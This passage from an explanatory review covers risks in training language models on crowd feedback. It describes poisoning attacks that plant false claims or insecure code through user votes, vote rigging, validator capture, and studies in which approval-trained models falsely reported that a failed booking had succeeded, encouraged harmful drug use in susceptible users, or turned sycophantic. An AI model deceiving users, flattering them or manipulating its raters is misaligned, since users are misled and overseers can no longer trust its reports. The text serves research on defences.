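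A more ambitious idea is to anticipate moral progress. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that merely following human values tends to reinforce the status quo. They trained versions of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of those times. They then tested whether a training method could keep up with each century's values in turn, and whether it could predict those of later centuries.

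The results were mixed. When Qiu, Zhang and colleagues used RLHF, the best method that projected past changes into the future scored 29.5 on the prediction task, against 23.3 for the best method that only followed current preferences. With direct preference optimisation, following current preferences did slightly better, at 31.7 against 31.3. The researchers called these findings exploratory. Their texts were almost entirely in English, and they found that the historical models had a limited ability to reflect changes in values.

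The scoring also counts closeness to later values as progress, which is a deeper problem. This fits the abolition of slavery, but it would equally reward a model for predicting a moral decline. History gives us good reason to doubt present majorities, but no formula for correcting them.

### Reflection, reasons and protected principles

Defenders of tracking can reply that a model should follow considered judgements instead of first reactions. An operator could give raters the main arguments, wait a few weeks and ask again, then give more weight to the views they still hold. This would filter out many passing moods and careless clicks. It would also take more of people's time, so fewer might take part, and whoever selected the arguments could influence the result.

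Reflection doesn't settle which values should count when a person's values change over their life. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that people should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. They also cite L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee. If Paul is right, even a carefully considered view may be a poor guide to what the same person will want after becoming a parent or surviving an illness.

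Asking raters for their reasons may help more. A rater who switches from "refuse" to "answer frankly" could explain that they had misread the question, had learned that refusals drive teenagers to worse sources, or now cared more about honesty than caution. The first explanation describes an error, the second a belief that experts can check, and only the third a change in values. Keswani and colleagues call for this kind of data because they couldn't tell from choices alone why their participants had changed.

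However, people don't always know their own reasons. At the end of the kidney study, participants who had finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. The ratings matched actual choices least well among the participants who had answered most consistently, apparently because they relied on a few facts but reported using more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and two other ways of comparing stated and actual reasons showed no difference.

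The last option is to protect some principles from ordinary rounds of feedback. A community might decide that no monthly vote can permit a model to help poison someone or to demean a minority. It could allow changes to these principles only after a long delay and with a large majority, much as many countries do with their constitutions. A burst of noise or a campaign of a few weeks would then have little effect on them.

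Making some principles hard to change has its own risk, because they may outlast the reasons for them. Someone also has to decide which principles to protect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses a proposal to base such principles on a fair process instead of a fixed set of values, and considers this more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct. But people would have to agree on what makes a process fair, and their views on fairness can also change, partly under the influence of the AI systems they use.

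## Manipulation of feedback by participants

Tiredness and shifting standards distort ratings unintentionally, but some participants also have reasons to distort them on purpose. A rater who wants franker answers can exaggerate that preference. A saboteur can use ratings to teach the model a false claim or a harmful habit that hardly anyone wants. A group can also take over validation and decide which of other people's ratings count. Exaggeration and sabotage need different responses, because only the exaggerating rater has a sincere view that the model should take into account.

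### Raters who exaggerate

Pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, which gives raters a reason to lie. In the earlier example of three replies to a teenager's question about drugs, 60% of raters liked the refusal best, but the frank reply with warnings won with a Borda score of 70% to the refusal's 60%. The refusal's supporters can reverse this result by falsely claiming to prefer the frank reply without warnings to the one with them. Each percentage point of raters who do this lowers the score of the reply with warnings by half a point, so the refusal wins once just over 20% of all raters lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that platforms have to choose incentives, sampling and voting rules that still work when participants try to manipulate the outcome.

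Some newer methods keep each rater's comparisons separate and estimate how much that person cares about each feature of an answer. They infer the strength of a preference from how consistently the rater chooses, so someone who always picks the warmer of two replies seems to care more about warmth than someone who does so 60% of the time. This gives raters another way to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that raters can game two such methods. One is designed to maximise total benefit, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, to make the worst-off rater as well off as possible.

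The following table adapts their example for the first method. One rater cares only about directness and the other only about warmth.

| | Directness | Warmth | Total benefit, honest reports | Total benefit if the first rater claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With honest reports, A wins and each rater gets a benefit of 0.5. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like directness, A appears to give them no benefit and B wins. The first rater's benefit rises to 0.75 and the other rater's falls to zero. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because a rater who pretends to get nothing from A looks like the worst-off person.

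In the worst case, one strategic rater can ruin the result of the first method. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a group in which everyone else slightly prefers the same answer. The remaining rater claims to care as strongly as the method allows about a feature that nobody cares about. This claim narrowly outweighs all the others combined, and the group loses nearly all the benefit it could have had. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited number. But this extreme case was built for a proof, so it is weak evidence of how much damage a typical liar would do.

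### What honesty costs in accuracy

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method for *k* raters can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best possible benefit, which is 1% with 100 raters. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that if a voting rule never rewards lying, it must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two particular options.

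Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic. They show that following a randomly chosen rater on each question is strategyproof, because a rater's answer matters only if the system picks that rater, and then the honest answer serves them best. The worst case for this method, described earlier, didn't arise in their data. Under their assumptions, a majority vote on each question is also strategyproof. Pooled training is too, if raters never choose at random and the model gives each answer in proportion to its support instead of always giving the top-scoring one.

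For random choice, this guarantee requires the operator to fix each rater's weight in advance. Reputation weights based on agreement violate that condition. Raters could build up weight by voting with the majority on questions they don't care about, then use it on the ones they do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof but much more accurate:

1. Estimate from each rater's own comparisons how much that person values each feature.
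2. Calculate a margin of error for each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' values instead of the average.
4. Choose the model that does best if the true values lie at the unfavourable end of those margins.

Suppose five raters value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims a value of 500, the average rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. That rater can move the median only by claiming a value below 3, which would make the model less warm.

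Lying can still pay slightly because the method has to estimate people's values from a limited number of choices. The most a rater can gain halves when everyone supplies four times as many comparisons. The method's loss of benefit, compared with the best possible model, is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons from each. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second term comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of raters. To double the number of raters without increasing it, an operator needs four times as many comparisons from each person, or eight times as many in total. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

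The guarantee also assumes that a developer can adjust every feature independently, such as making a model warmer without making it less direct. Real answers often involve trade-offs, such as the one between frankness and caution in the drug example. A median also ignores how strongly people at the extremes feel, so it would do little for a small group with a great need, such as the students who depend on Pell Grants.

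*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts raters' weights round by round so that honest feedback earns them more influence or pay in the long run. On questions of value, this method faces the same difficulty as other reputation weights.

### Planting a false belief with votes

If a company trains its model on users' votes, a saboteur can influence the model without access to the company's computers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who can only write prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then gives it a thumbs up when it does.

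Hillel and colleagues expanded the study in 2026. In that version's main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size.

| What the attacker planted | Planted answer chosen from two options | Planted answer given to an open question |
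|---|---|---|
| A claim that an invented animal exists | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| An insecure way of connecting to websites in computer code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only its general abilities wouldn't have noticed the attack.

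Code is the most worrying case because the effect carried over to normal use. False facts were much harder to plant. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the model described the invented animal as real in only 16% of its free answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it abandon what it has learned.

The size of the effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With direct preference optimisation, the planted claim appeared in 11% of choices and 5% of free answers. These effects are far smaller than the main results, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

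Restricting users to voting provides some protection. When the attacker could add training examples directly, the model chose the false claim in 97% of trials and stated it in 93% of free-form answers. An open scheme that lets contributors write the answers would lose this protection.

The experiments differed from a real product in several ways. The models were small, a tenth of all feedback was malicious, and the training used every rating without screening. Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the planted statement 43% of the time, but they couldn't train it on the votes. They also note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Validators who read the attacker's odd prompts might well reject the ratings. Insecure code would be harder to catch, because it does what the user asked for.

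### How much poisoned feedback is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a larger crowd makes poisoning harder. In Hillel and colleagues' tests with fake news, the attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time after they added 10,000 ordinary ratings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning on example answers. In its tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, adding clean examples made little difference to the attack's success.

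Other work measures poisoning as a share of the data. *GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on preference training needed to poison 1 to 5%. But in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the comparisons succeeded on only 30% of new prompts for one model and 7% for another. Both models had learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in at least 98% of the poisoned pairs, yet they seldom produced such answers. This is possibly because direct preference optimisation teaches a model which of two answers is preferred, which doesn't necessarily make the model likely to produce the preferred one.

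The theoretical results are more reassuring about large crowds. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many comparisons an attacker must add to give a model a chosen behaviour. As Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarise that work, the number grows in proportion to the original data. Yang and colleagues themselves study an attacker who reverses existing votes. For a simple class of models trained with direct preference optimisation, they prove that

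$$\text{reversed votes needed} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here *g* measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and each reversed vote can cancel at most 2β of that pull. Doubling the amount of honest data of the same kind roughly doubles the pull, so the minimum number of votes the attacker must reverse also roughly doubles.

These findings may be compatible because the attackers want different things. If thousands of people have rated replies about drugs, a saboteur has to outweigh them. Hardly anyone rates statements about an invented animal, so honest ratings have almost no effect on that subject. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. If this explanation is right, a large crowd protects popular subjects much better than obscure ones, and a scheme isn't necessarily safe just because 99% of its raters are honest.

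Repeated retraining can also undo an attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but a later round of clean preference training deactivated it. A feedback loop gives developers regular opportunities to do such training, but saboteurs can also use it to try again.

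### Capturing the validators

A group that controls validation can change the result without submitting any false ratings, by choosing which honest ones to reject. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed many majority verdicts on harmfulness.

Suppose a scheme draws five validators at random from a large pool for each item, and the majority decides. A party that holds a share *q* of the pool controls the item if it gets at least three of the seats, which happens with probability

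$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

This is about 6% if the party holds 20% of the pool and 32% if it holds 40%. The table compares this rule with two others.

| Party's share of the pool | Controls a majority of 5 | Controls a majority of 15 | Can approve an item when 4 of 5 must agree | Can block an item when 4 of 5 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 9% | 66% |

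Larger panels make manipulation harder as long as the manipulating party controls less than half the pool, but they take more work per item. Requiring four votes out of five, as TRUST does for its human voters, makes it harder for that party to get bad items approved but much easier for it to block good ones.

Blocking ratings can by itself reverse a result. Suppose 66% of raters prefer answer A, and honest validators would approve every rating. A party that controls 40% of the validator pool and blocks ratings for A whenever it can would remove about two thirds of those ratings. Support for A would then fall to 40% of the remaining ratings.

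Capturing an open pool can also be cheap. If 1,000 honest validators have each deposited $20, a newcomer needs 667 accounts to hold 40% of the pool, which takes about $13,300 in refundable deposits. If the scheme pays validators for agreeing with the majority, the honest ones lose money whenever the newcomer outvotes them. Some may then leave, which increases the newcomer's share.

Huang and colleagues state that TRUST guarantees correct verdicts if 30% of participants are adversarial, and report that it withstood 20% corruption in tests. If five voters decided each item by simple majority, a party with 30% of the pool would control the verdict on 16% of items, so the guarantee must rely on larger panels or on TRUST's automated checks.

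### A wrong verdict on a public fact

Token-weighted voting has already produced a wrong answer to a question that anyone could check. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. Polymarket settles bets through a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose a result by depositing $750, others can challenge it, and holders of UMA's token vote on disputes.

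CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market, on which people had bet about $7 million, settled as "yes" in late March although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Many users suspected that a large token holder had manipulated the vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* states that one large holder cast enough "yes" votes to sway the outcome. According to CoinDesk, Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon, but stood by the voting process and refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure".

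Bettors could recognise this error because governments announce their agreements. If a similar vote decided whether a chatbot should discuss drugs with teenagers, no announcement would show that a large token holder had overruled everyone else.

Rankings of AI models are another target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's position. Only about 1% of new comparisons involve any particular model, but votes on other models also affect its rank because the site calculates all the scores together. The researchers didn't rig the live site, and moving up a close ranking is easier than changing how a model behaves. Still, the result shows that a small number of dishonest votes can affect an outcome even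 when honest votes vastly outnumber them.

### Defences and what they give up

An operator can limit each person's influence on the result. If the scheme counts at most ten ratings per person in each round, the 200 poisoned ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* would require 20 accounts instead of one. Such a cap discards ratings from the most active raters, and it gives little protection unless the operator can also prevent Sybil attacks. Because obscure subjects are probably the easiest to poison, the operator could also refuse to train on any subject until enough different people have rated it. Small communities would then have little influence over subjects that only they care about.

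Robust averaging reduces the effect of extreme scores. Suppose 90 people give an answer 60 points out of 100 and ten saboteurs give it zero. The average is 54, but it returns to 60 if the operator drops the highest and lowest tenth of scores. The result would be the same if the ten were sincere people whose values had changed before everyone else's. Robust averaging is even less suited to choices between two answers, because these contain no extreme scores. The median of such votes is the majority's choice, which doesn't show how large the minority was.

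Delaying acceptance gives people time to spot an attack before the model learns from it. Harris and Waggoner suggested waiting at least a week, while UMA allowed two hours for challenges in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). But the model falls further behind public opinion during the delay, and the delay helps only if someone independent can act on a complaint. In the Ukraine case, users who disputed the result had to appeal to the same token holders whose vote had produced it.

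Audits can supply that independence if the auditors come from outside the pool of validators. Suppose a party with 20% of the pool gives a wrong verdict on every item it controls. If auditors recheck 50 random items, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those verdicts. On a question of value, however, two honest panels may disagree. Auditors could look for accounts that nearly always vote together, but members of a religious community might do that without conspiring. The auditors also become an authority that somebody has to choose and an attacker may try to corrupt.

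Finally, an operator can keep questions of fact and safety out of the vote. Experts could check whether a drug dose is right, and automated tools could scan a model's code for known weaknesses before release. These checks would catch some of the worst sabotage even if every validator were corrupt. They have to target specific risks, since the general test in *LLM Hypnosis* missed the planted behaviour. They also give whoever writes them a veto over the community, and they can't detect a campaign that shifts the model's values without making its output false or dangerous.

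### Open crowds and hired workforces

There are strong reasons to think that outsiders can corrupt an open crowd more easily than raters hired through a vendor. A company can check hired raters' identities, train them, compare their work and dismiss or sue them. A stranger can't simply open 667 accounts. In an open scheme, anyone with a grudge, a political cause or a product to sell can join, and payment in tokens attracts people who care only about the money.

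However, a small workforce is more exposed to insiders. To corrupt a tenth of the raters, an attacker would have to bribe four of 40 hired raters but 1,000 of 10,000 genuine volunteers. One hired rater who judges 30 answers an hour could produce 200 poisoned ratings in a working day. The developer can also influence all the raters at once by changing their instructions, and the public may never find out. An open scheme with a public record at least lets outsiders look for suspicious patterns.

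No study seems to have tested attacks on both a closed workforce and an open scheme under equal conditions. A closed workforce is probably safer against strangers who want to plant a specific harmful behaviour, because an open scheme has to let them in and a few hundred ratings may be enough. But a closed workforce offers little protection against a developer who wants the model to favour the company's own views. An operator could let anyone submit ratings but draw the validators by lot from people whose identities it has checked. Buying tokens or opening accounts would then no longer give anyone control over validation, although the operator could still rig the draw.

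## Models that influence the people they learn from

Even if an operator kept out every saboteur, a model could still shift the values it should follow, because its answers can influence the people who rate it.

Suppose 55% of a community want a chatbot to answer the teenager's question about drugs frankly, 45% want it to refuse, and training makes the model always give the more popular reply. Each month, 5% of the people who still prefer the other reply switch to preferring the one the model gives. After a year, 76% prefer the frank reply. The developer sees approval climbing and may conclude that the model serves its users well. But if the frank reply had started with 45% support, the same process would have cut its support to 24%, so a small difference at the start determines which reply most people end up preferring.

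Every rating in this example is honest, and a blockchain would record all of them correctly, so validators would have no reason to reject any. The shift happens because the model's replies are more one-sided than its users' opinions. If the model gave each reply in proportion to how many people preferred it, and both replies were equally persuasive, as many people would change their minds in one direction as in the other, and average opinion would stay the same.

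### Reward functions that change

Training normally assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything the AI might do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person might be in. They write the state of mind as θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgement. An action *a* in situation *s* can change both the situation and the person, with probability

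$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A person can therefore score the same action differently after the AI has influenced them. The AI counts as influencing someone if their state of mind develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first showing at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. If the AI shows them twice, the total depends on whether his old or new views are used to score each showing.

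| Whose judgement counts | First showing | Second showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 | +100 | +200 |

Doing nothing scores zero. An AI that serves Bob's judgement at each moment scores zero after two showings and more than zero after three, so it gains by changing him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent change between them. If the long-run average score is higher after influence than the AI could achieve without it, an AI that adds up scores moment by moment will choose influence once it plans far enough ahead.

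RLHF most resembles the last row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an AI should try to satisfy when people change. Each has a serious cost.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | Changing the person can pay off |
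| The person's final judgement | Earlier objections count for nothing, which leaves the most room for influence |
| The person's initial judgement | It holds people to views they might outgrow |
| The judgements the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their views beyond that, and may still gain from influence |
| The judgement at each moment, as long as the person's views develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
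| Only the immediate reaction | It rewards clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and satisfying it can still change the person |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An AI that serves people's initial wishes can still influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

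The last notion, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a strategy π only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where *EU* is the expected total score. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome or at least accept. In Bob's case it permits none, because the original Bob objects to every showing.

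No formula can settle which influence is acceptable, because very different situations can produce the same numbers. Bob's scores would also fit a pupil who dreads music lessons and comes to love them, and most people would judge that influence differently. The difficulty remains even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each one changes, which is more than any real developer knows.

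Asking people again doesn't necessarily undo the influence either. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories in a new round of feedback. Carroll and colleagues analyse one person at a time, but they think their analysis could be adapted to the combined preferences of a group.

### What models learn from approval

Later experiments have tested whether training on approval produces such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users marked the model down for admitting errors, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

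In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how common such people are.

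Ratings from real people show only a weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check whether raters favoured answers that validated what a user had said. When Chatbot Arena visitors judged answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less validating one in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

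Training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes an explanation. If the whole Chatbot Arena difference were treated as a reward for validation, a chatbot that was equally likely to give either kind of answer before training would afterwards choose the validating one 59% of the time with a penalty of β = 1, and 97% of the time with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1.

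Giving a model information about a user can make it agree with that user more often, without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a profile of the user just before the question. The share of answers in which the model agreed when it should have challenged the user rose by 7 percentage points.

### ChatGPT's withdrawn update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

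The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. It also noted that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

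Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it.

OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company then planned to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user tests look good. A sudden change in personality is fairly easy to notice, but people might not complain about a model that slowly won them over to the views it expressed.

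### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta tested the effect of giving user approval more weight in its chatbot's training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "love", reactions that people can leave on the chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages do, so they raised the share to 10% in the training examples to give the model enough hearts to learn from.

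They combined this reward model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which had learned from trained annotators. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts. Real users then tried the three resulting versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
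|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply if the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and safety scores fell. The heart model sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

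After the 28% increase, about 128 messages in 100,000 received a heart, up from 100. The method therefore gives a lot of influence to the few people who leave hearts. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and Han and colleagues found that the model's tone had become more cheerful. They didn't measure whether users' opinions changed.

The heart model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in heart reactions from real users. Accurately predicting what people will like doesn't prevent the problem, because the goodbyes did earn more hearts.

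### How far AI moves opinion

Persuasion experiments show how much a model could change its raters' views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policies in written conversations. The models shifted participants' agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did.

The models seem to have succeeded mainly by supplying more information. Their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. Raters who approve of a persuasive answer may therefore be rewarding false claims.

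When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Persuasion seems much weaker when it is hidden in ordinary chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

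The hidden arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant, but a broader measure based on three questions showed a small effect.

One reason was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings went on to hear the arguments more than twice as often, and their views shifted no further than other people's. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

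These results suggest that a chatbot cannot easily change public opinion unnoticed, but they are less reassuring about raters. A feedback scheme asks people to read answers about disputed subjects, which removes the main obstacle Velez and colleagues found. In an earlier part of their study, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction to present social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

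Training on approval may limit some kinds of persuasion. People exposed to the hidden arguments found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues also used a reward model as a stand-in for users' preferences, and it scored hidden persuasion higher than open persuasion in reply to the same messages. Training on approval might therefore discourage the open arguments that work best, while leaving subtle ones in place.

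Approval is also a poor test of whether influence is good for people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Participants who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against one, and they reported more trust in AI. Training a model on these ratings would reward the misleading conversations.

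### Do people and models converge?

The concern about feedback loops is that many small influences will add up over years, and these experiments can't show whether they will. In all three, the researchers told the AI which side to argue, and no model learned from the participants' reactions.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots adapted to information about the user. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on this personalisation. Growing trust could make people easier to influence later, but the study didn't measure whether their values moved towards the model's.

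Some evidence suggests that AI does not simply create an echo chamber. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. These lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days and showed no sign of strengthening them. If raters respond the same way, their feedback might become less stable without moving towards the model's position.

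In a direct test, researchers would give one group a model regularly retrained on that group's feedback, give a similar group a model that never changes, and measure both groups' values for several years. The first group's values should change more than the second's if its approval rises because the model has changed those values, but not if it rises because the model has adapted to the values the group started with.

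### Raters who don't use the model

An operator can collect ratings from people who have never used the model. Williams and colleagues argue that these outside annotators are harder to manipulate than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it. The model can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people in which models trained with RLHF learned to convince annotators that wrong answers were right.

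The ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined offer some support for using outsiders. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena visitors favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points. In the Community Alignment data set, annotators from five countries favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. But the two groups judged different conversations under different instructions, so the annotators' independence may not explain the difference.

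Outsiders are also less likely to know what users need. As more people use AI, those who don't will become less representative of the community. They may still pick up a model's views from friends or the news.

### Comparison groups

An operator that wants to keep users as raters can measure the model's influence by giving a random group an older version or no model. Suppose support for frank replies rises by 12 points among users of the new model and by 4 points in the comparison group. About 8 points of the rise then came from the new model. The estimate will be too low if users pass on their new views to people in the comparison group.

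Velez and colleagues show that such comparisons are practical. Judging by their margin of error, though, an operator would need about 37,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift on a yes-or-no question. A small community could detect only much larger shifts.

The operator would still have to decide what to do about the 8 points. Training on the comparison group's views would remove the model's influence from the feedback, but it would also discard anything users had learned from the model. Carroll and colleagues identify this drawback in following the judgements people would have had without the AI.

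### Feedback after reflection

Delaying the ratings would remove some of the influence. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about six sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared after five to ten months. They questioned people only once in that time, so the study doesn't show whether waiting a week would help.

Hearing the other side may also help. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory. Delay also gives people time to discover facts, such as that a booking never went through.

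None of these studies trained a model on delayed or corrected ratings, so it is uncertain how useful such ratings would be in a feedback loop. If the model has permanently changed what raters value, reflection can't reverse that change, and delayed ratings will only record the new values more reliably.

### Fixed principles and outside vetoes

A rule that applies regardless of what users approve of could limit the harm. When Costello and colleagues told a model to provide only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell sharply. Such a rule works best where somebody can check the facts, and it wouldn't prevent a model from influencing values through its choice of true facts.

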